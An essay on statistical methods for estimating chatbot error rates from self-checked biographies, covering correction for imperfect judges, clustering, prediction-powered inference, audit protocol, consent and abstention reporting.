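Marco Bastos, one of the researchers on the Irish and Indian study, argued that the more accurate people believe these tools to be, the less likely they are to check the answers (*ChatGPT's LGBTQIA+-related answers up to 84% less accurate than Google searches*, University College Dublin news release, 2025). This is plausible, but the study did not test it, as it used only one model. The 84% in the title is a difference in percentage points, such as that between 3 and 24 correct answers out of 25.

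Checking a tool's answers less often is reasonable if the tool has improved in every subject. If it has improved unevenly, a user may see the gain in subjects they know and stop checking in subjects where the tool has improved little. People with detailed Wikipedia articles or staff pages are especially likely to make this mistake, because their own lives are among the subjects a model handles best.

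Accurate and inaccurate passages can also occur in the same text. The reporter Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry combined accurate career details with a largely invented section on controversies. A stranger who confirmed his degree on a university page might well have believed the rest. Savage recognized the false material because he could judge both parts.

A well-documented person can make the test harder by asking about details that few pages mention, such as their first summer job or the subject of a school prize. They could also ask about a friend or relative with little presence online, if that person agrees and helps mark the answers. If the chatbot is right about a senator's voting record but invents a career for her brother, she has a better idea of what to expect when she asks about a little-known job applicant.

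## Estimating error rates elsewhere from self-checked biographies

A researcher might ask a few hundred people to check what a model writes about them, then use the results to estimate how often the model is wrong about medicine or history. The raw count of false claims is not enough for this, because the people checking make mistakes and biographies contain a different mix of facts from articles about illnesses.

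### Correcting for imperfect judges

Medical screening has the same problem, because some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. In a self-audit, the subject corresponds to the test and a false claim corresponds to the disease.

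Let p be the true error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Subjects catch a share d of the false claims and wrongly reject a share f of the true ones, so the share of claims they mark false is

q = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

In an invented example, 200 people check 20 claims each about themselves and mark 800 of the 4,000 as false, so q is 0.20. If the detection rate d is 0.95 and the false-alarm rate f is 0.03, then p is 0.17 / 0.92, or about 18.5 percent, which is about 739 false claims. The table compares the subjects with invented strangers who judge the same claims with a detection rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.155.

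| | Subjects | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 702 | 296 |
| False claims missed | 37 | 443 |
| True claims wrongly rejected | 98 | 505 |
| Total marked false | 800 | 801 |

The two totals are almost the same, although the strangers miss 12 times as many false claims. A plausible raw count is therefore no evidence that the judges know anything. The formula gives 18.5 percent for both groups, but only if the tester knows each group's d and f precisely.

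Small mistakes in these rates matter much more for poor judges because the formula divides by d − f. This difference is 0.92 for the subjects but only 0.20 for strangers who catch 40 percent of false claims and reject 20 percent of true ones. If the tester sets f two points too low, the estimate rises from 18.5 to 20.2 percent for the subjects and from 18.5 to 25.9 percent for the strangers.

When d equals f, the marks contain no information about the error rate, and the formula fails because it divides by zero. It also fails when judges reject nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of chatbot conversations in which an automatic checker flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover those defects from the checker's output. The paper also warns against using a judge's accuracy on one unit to correct a count of another. For example, even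 if 90 percent of subjects notice that a biography contains an error, they may not catch 90 percent of its false claims.

A judge's rates may also change with the subject matter. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged other models' answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers, its d − f was 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology. When it judged Qwen 2.5 7B's biology answers, its d − f was 0.38. Correcting one model's score with the judge's rates for another could even make the better model appear clearly worse.

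Fiedler's judges were programs, and people judging claims about their own lives may be more consistent. A tester should still measure d and f using errors from the model under test, and should not reuse those values for doctors who check medical answers.

### Why 4,000 claims are worth fewer than 1,000

If the 4,000 marks were independent and the tester knew d and f exactly, the 95 percent margin around 18.5 percent would be about 1.35 points either way. But claims about one person tend to be true or false together. A senator's biography may be almost entirely correct, while a single mix-up may put 20 false claims in the biography of a nurse who shares her name with an actress.

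The within-person correlation measures this tendency. With a correlation of 0.2, if one claim about a person is marked false, the chance that another claim about the same person is also marked false rises from 20 to 36 percent. When everybody checks the same number of claims, the design effect shows how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (claims per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8

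The 4,000 claims therefore contain about as much information as 833 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √4.8, from 1.35 to 2.95 points. If every mark is right, it grows from 1.2 to 2.6. The next table shows how different designs would perform with the same correlation.

| People × claims each | Total claims | Equivalent independent claims | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 833 | 2.95 points |
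| 200 × 40 | 8,000 | 909 | 2.83 points |
| 400 × 10 | 4,000 | 1,429 | 2.25 points |
| 400 × 20 | 8,000 | 1,667 | 2.09 points |

Doubling the number of claims each person checks hardly reduces the margin of error, but recruiting twice as many people and giving each half as many claims reduces it by about a quarter. It is therefore better to ask each person to check ten claims drawn at random from their biography than to check a long biography in full.

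The 0.2 is an invented figure, and a real audit has to estimate the correlation from its own data. The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups of related questions. Allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) does this calculation for model tests.

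### Uncertainty about the judges

The margin of 2.95 points still assumes that the tester knows d and f. In reality the tester estimates them from claims whose truth is already established, such as planted ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, which has three parts:

variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + d(1 − d)p²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/r] / (d − f)²

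Here n is the number of claims in the main audit, m the number of claims known to be false, and r the number known to be true. To allow for clustering, the tester multiplies the first part by the design effect. With 300 known claims of each kind, the margin in the invented example becomes 3.4 points, so the true error rate probably lies between about 15 and 22 percent. The margin would be somewhat wider still if each subject judged several of the known claims.

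Nearly all of the added uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because about four fifths of the claims are true and a small f applies to all of them. The tester should therefore use more true than false claims in the known set. In the invented example, the best mix is between three and four true claims for every false one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends choosing the mix that gives the narrowest interval. Using mostly true claims also suits self-audits, because true statements cannot plant a false memory.

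An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how imprecise a corrected estimate can be when a test's accuracy has been checked on too few people. In a health study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors gives an estimate of 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 10 percent. Most of this uncertainty arises because the test's specificity (one minus its false-alarm rate) was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

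Simulating the margin of error is often easier than calculating it from the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and each time also redrew the judge's two rates from their likely range and applied Rogan and Gladen's formula. For a self-audit, the tester would redraw people instead of papers, keeping each person's answers together, which automatically accounts for clustering.

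### Who takes part

A precise estimate for the people who volunteered can still be wrong for the wider population. Suppose half the population has almost no presence on the web, but only a fifth of the volunteers do. If the error rate is 40 percent for people with almost no web presence and 10 percent for the rest, the average is 16 percent for the volunteers and 25 percent for the population.

Weighting can correct this. Each volunteer with little web presence counts as 2.5 people, and each of the others as 0.625. Edwards and colleagues weighted their study in a similar way because the 19 of 244 women who refused the test differed from the rest in age, education and other respects. The weighting raised their corrected estimate only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent.

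Weights can adjust only for characteristics that the tester has recorded. Web presence is hard to record well because no single count measures what a model has stored about a person. Li and Shi found that citations explain only about a third of the variation in whether a model recognises a researcher. People may also refuse to take part for reasons that affect the model's answers about them, such as a criminal conviction or a common name that has caused trouble before.

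If groups differ in how well they judge, Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group with its own rates. A retired politician who has read dozens of profiles of himself may catch more errors than someone who has never seen one, so applying an average d and f to both would distort the comparison between them.

### From biographies to other subjects

The same weighting offers a way to estimate error rates in other subjects. The tester sorts the claims in the checked biographies into types and calculates an error rate for each type. Then the tester counts how common each type is in the other texts:

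estimated error rate = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …

Each w is a type's share of the claims in the new texts, and each e is that type's error rate in the biographies.

A text's expected accuracy depends on its mix of guessable and open-valued claims. In the survey of EU residents by Staufer and Morehouse, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83 percent for guessable attributes, 7 percent for open-valued ones and 45 percent overall. At those rates, a text in which one fifth of the claims are guessable would have an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 83 + 0.8 × 7, or about 22 percent. If four fifths were guessable, it would be about 68 percent, so the overall figure of 45 percent applies to neither text. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since GPT-4o received hints in the survey and could not abstain.

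Other subjects also have guessable and open-valued facts. For example, a medicine's ability to cause nausea is guessable because many medicines cause it, while the year a regulator approved the medicine is open-valued. But the survey contains no well-documented people, so the tester cannot simply apply its two rates to medicines and also has to sort claims by how much has been written about them. The next table uses invented figures for both the error rates and the two kinds of text.

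| Type of claim | Error rate in biographies | Share of claims about random people | Share of claims about a common illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable, well documented | 3% | 5% | 25% |
| Guessable, little documented | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Open-valued, well documented | 8% | 10% | 65% |
| Open-valued, little documented | 60% | 55% | 8% |
| Expected error rate | | 37% | 11% |

A model that is wrong about 37 percent of the claims in these biographies would thus be wrong about 11 percent of those in the article on the illness. More than two fifths of the errors in that article would come from the 8 percent of its claims that are open-valued and little documented, which might be details of a rare complication or a small trial. Someone deciding which claims to check would find this breakdown more useful than the average error rate.

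### Why the rates may not carry over

This calculation assumes that a model's error rate for each type is the same in every subject. Nobody has shown that it is, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

Because of privacy training, an error rate measured on biographies can be too low an estimate for other subjects. If developers have taught a model to decline questions about little-documented private people, the biographies it still writes will contain fewer errors than its answers about equally obscure medicines, which it has no privacy reason to decline.

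Name conflation has the opposite effect. Thousands of people may share a name, while most illnesses have their own, so an error rate that includes mixed-up people will be too high for medicine. The tester can reduce this problem by counting conflation errors separately and excluding them when estimating error rates in other fields. Some would still be relevant, since a model can also confuse medicines with similar names or court cases with the same surname.

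"Little documented" can also mean different things. Three web pages that mention a nurse may be a staff list, a race result and an obituary that names her as a niece, while three articles about a rare disease may be careful reviews that agree on all the main facts. A popular diet may have thousands of pages that contradict one another. Labeling topics by number of pages would group the nurse with the rare disease and count the diet as well documented.

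Finally, many questions outside biography require reasoning as well as recall, and a model's error rate on biographies is poor evidence of its error rate on these. To work out a child's dose of a medicine, for example, a model must combine the child's weight with the recommended amount per kilogram and the daily maximum. It can get every fact right and still reach a wrong dose. A model may also be more accurate on such questions than on biographies, because one that cannot recall a nurse's employer may be excellent at arithmetic.

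### Testing the prediction with experts

The assumption is easy to test in principle. A researcher would first publish the predicted error rate for each type of claim in a second subject, such as 8 percent for open-valued, well-documented claims about illnesses. The same version of the model would then write articles on randomly chosen illnesses, with the same settings and in the same week as the biographies. Doctors would check a random sample of the claims against the medical literature.

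The doctors are imperfect judges too, so they would need planted claims to measure their own d and f. The researcher should check the predictions separately for each type of fact. If the model does better than predicted on open-valued facts and worse on guessable ones, the two errors may cancel, making the predicted total right for this text but wrong for one with a different mix of facts.

The test would need many articles. With ten claims from each of 100 articles and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same article, the margin of error around an overall error rate of 11 percent is about 3 percentage points, before allowing for the doctors' mistakes or the uncertainty in the prediction. That margin is small enough to distinguish 11 percent from 20 percent, but not from 13 percent.

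A topic closer to biography would be a sensible first test. Head teachers could check what the model writes about their schools, and curators what it writes about their museums. Like people checking their own biographies, they know the facts directly, but the model's privacy training should have less effect on what it writes. If error rates from biographies fail to predict errors about schools, there is little point in using them to estimate errors about medicine.

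### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

Subjects' time limits the size of any self-audit. A program that checks claims against web pages can mark thousands of them cheaply, but it may be biased. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the usual dilemma as a choice between, say, 100 human labels, which give an unbiased but noisy estimate, and 5,000 automatic ones, which give a precise estimate that may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

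estimate = H + λ × (A − a)

- H is the share of claims that subjects mark false in a small random sample.
- a is the share that the program marks false in the same sample.
- A is the share that the program marks false in a much larger set.
- λ determines how much the program's marks count.

In another invented example, the program marks 30 percent of 10,000 claims as false. Subjects and the program both check another 400 claims from the same source.

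| | Program marks false | Program marks true |
|---|---|---|
| Subject marks false | 64 | 12 |
| Subject marks true | 52 | 272 |

The subjects mark 19 percent as false and the program marks 29 percent. The program's extra 10 points of supposed errors cancel out because they occur in both A and a. The remaining difference, between 30 and 29 percent, suggests that the sample of 400 happened to contain slightly fewer errors than usual. With λ set at 1, the estimate is 20 percent.

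Setting λ to 1 does not make the estimate more precise here, because the program disagrees with the subjects too often. If the claims are independent, the margin is 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the subjects' marks alone. The best value of λ is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 19.5 percent with a margin of 3.1 points. The subjects' marks alone would need about 600 claims instead of 400 to reach that margin.

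*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the program is biased. But if the program's marks are unrelated to the subjects' marks, the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) require as many human labels as a study without the program.

A tester could instead measure the program's own d and f on the 400 claims and use Rogan and Gladen's formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this formula is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. But with the formula, the tester can reuse d and f in another study if they stay the same there.

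Prediction-powered inference corrects the program's mistakes but not the subjects'. The 19.5 percent figure estimates the share of claims that subjects would mark false if they checked them all. If subjects catch 95 percent of false claims and wrongly mark 3 percent of true claims as false, the true error rate would be (0.195 − 0.03) / 0.92, or about 17.9 percent. A complete analysis therefore needs both prediction-powered inference and this correction for subjects' mistakes.

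### The biographies of 524 computer scientists

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version on biographies of 524 computer scientists written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared each biography with a list of facts that another team had collected in 2023, to estimate the share of biography–fact pairs that were consistent.

The cheap judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. One or more copies of it considered a pair and explained their reasoning, and another copy read the explanations and answered yes, no or uncertain. If the answer was "uncertain", the copies could read each other's arguments and try again. If the answer was still "uncertain" after the last round, the program in effect chose yes or no at random. Adding copies improved accuracy more than adding a second round.

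Cowen-Breen and colleagues gave each method 250 pairs with trusted labels and a limited budget for the cheap judge, and simulated this 500,000 times. Their method, which decides how much of the budget to spend on each version of the debate, had a smaller error than the alternatives at every budget they tried. At the largest budgets, its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer about 94 percent of the time.

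However, the trusted labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the biographies, and not from people. Each label was the majority verdict of five of its answers. The researchers justify this with an earlier check in which ChatGPT agreed with human labellers on more than 95 percent of 100 samples. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model can help predict an expensive model's verdicts, but it does not measure whether the biographies are true.

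It also measures only whether a biography agrees with a list of facts, which is narrower than precision, the share of the biography's claims that are true. One biography gave 1945 as the year Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs. The fact list had 1946, so the pair counted as inconsistent. An invented prize in the same biography would not have affected the result if no fact on the list concerned prizes. In a self-audit, living computer scientists would mark a random sample of the claims in their own biographies. Their marks would replace Gemini's votes, and the statistical method would stay the same.

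### A workable protocol

A first serious study could use 400 people, 100 at each of four levels of web presence: no trace, a few pages, many pages, and a Wikipedia article. Researchers would sample the first three groups at random from a survey panel and the last from Wikipedia. They would record how many people refuse and weight each level by its share of the population. With ten claims per person, the margin of error within a level is around 4.5 points, small enough to detect a large difference between well-documented and little-documented people.

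1. The researchers publish their plan before asking the model anything. Staufer and colleagues recommend that an audit state which kinds of claim it covers, what the outputs can't prove, what counts as adequate evidence and who is supposed to act on the results.
2. Subjects write down the main facts of their lives before they see the model's version.
3. The researchers send the same prompt for everybody, with the name and one identifying detail, from an account with no saved memory. The detail should be of the same kind for everyone, because Staufer and colleagues warn that such details can steer the model towards stereotypes.
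4. They ask once with web search off and once with it on, and save the model version, the date and the full answers.
5. An assistant splits the answers into claims, labels each by type and documentation, and draws ten at random from each answer.
6. The assistant adds one planted false claim and three that documents have shown to be true. Each subject then has 24 claims to mark, in random order, as true, false or undecidable. Across 400 subjects this gives 400 known false claims and 1,200 known true ones.
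7. A second assistant looks for documents on a random sample of about 200 ordinary marks, including both accepted and rejected claims. This shows whether subjects judge the model's real errors as well as they judge the planted ones.
8. The researchers correct each level with its own d and f where the data allow, apply the weights, and calculate the margins by redrawing whole people.

Repeating each prompt would reduce the noise from the model's varying answers, up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores, because this can change what the model answers. To compare two models, the researchers should give both the same subjects and analyse the difference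 for each person. Someone who is hard for one model is probably hard for the other, so this removes much of the noise.

The audit should also question models in the subjects' own languages, because a model may give more correct details about a Greek teacher when asked in Greek. Staufer and colleagues list as a limitation that the survey tool LMP2 worked only in English and in the Latin alphabet.

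### Consent and data protection

Subjects need to know that the company behind the model will receive their names, which participants in the LMP2 study explicitly agreed to. The LMP2 tool did not keep the true values people entered once their session ended. A study that checks documents has to keep some of these values longer, so it should store names separately from marks and delete each document after checking it. Claims about a spouse or child are also that person's personal data, which is another reason to let subjects remove claims before anyone else reads them.

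Lawyers disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Staufer argues that a fact a model has learned counts as personal data under the GDPR if it concerns an identifiable person and others can reasonably retrieve it. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the opposing view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that training turns personal details into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to anyone. The disagreement matters to a person who wants a model corrected, but much less to the researchers, because they will hold a list of names with verdicts on claims about each person's life, which is personal data under either view.

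### Reporting abstentions

The published results should give the share of abstentions at each level of web presence, separately for search on and off, because a model with a lower error rate can still make more false claims per request if it abstains less often. Suppose two models write 20 claims whenever they answer. The first abstains for 60 percent of people and gets 25 percent of its claims wrong, while the second abstains for 10 percent and gets 20 percent wrong. The first then makes an average of 2 false claims per request, and the second makes 3.6.
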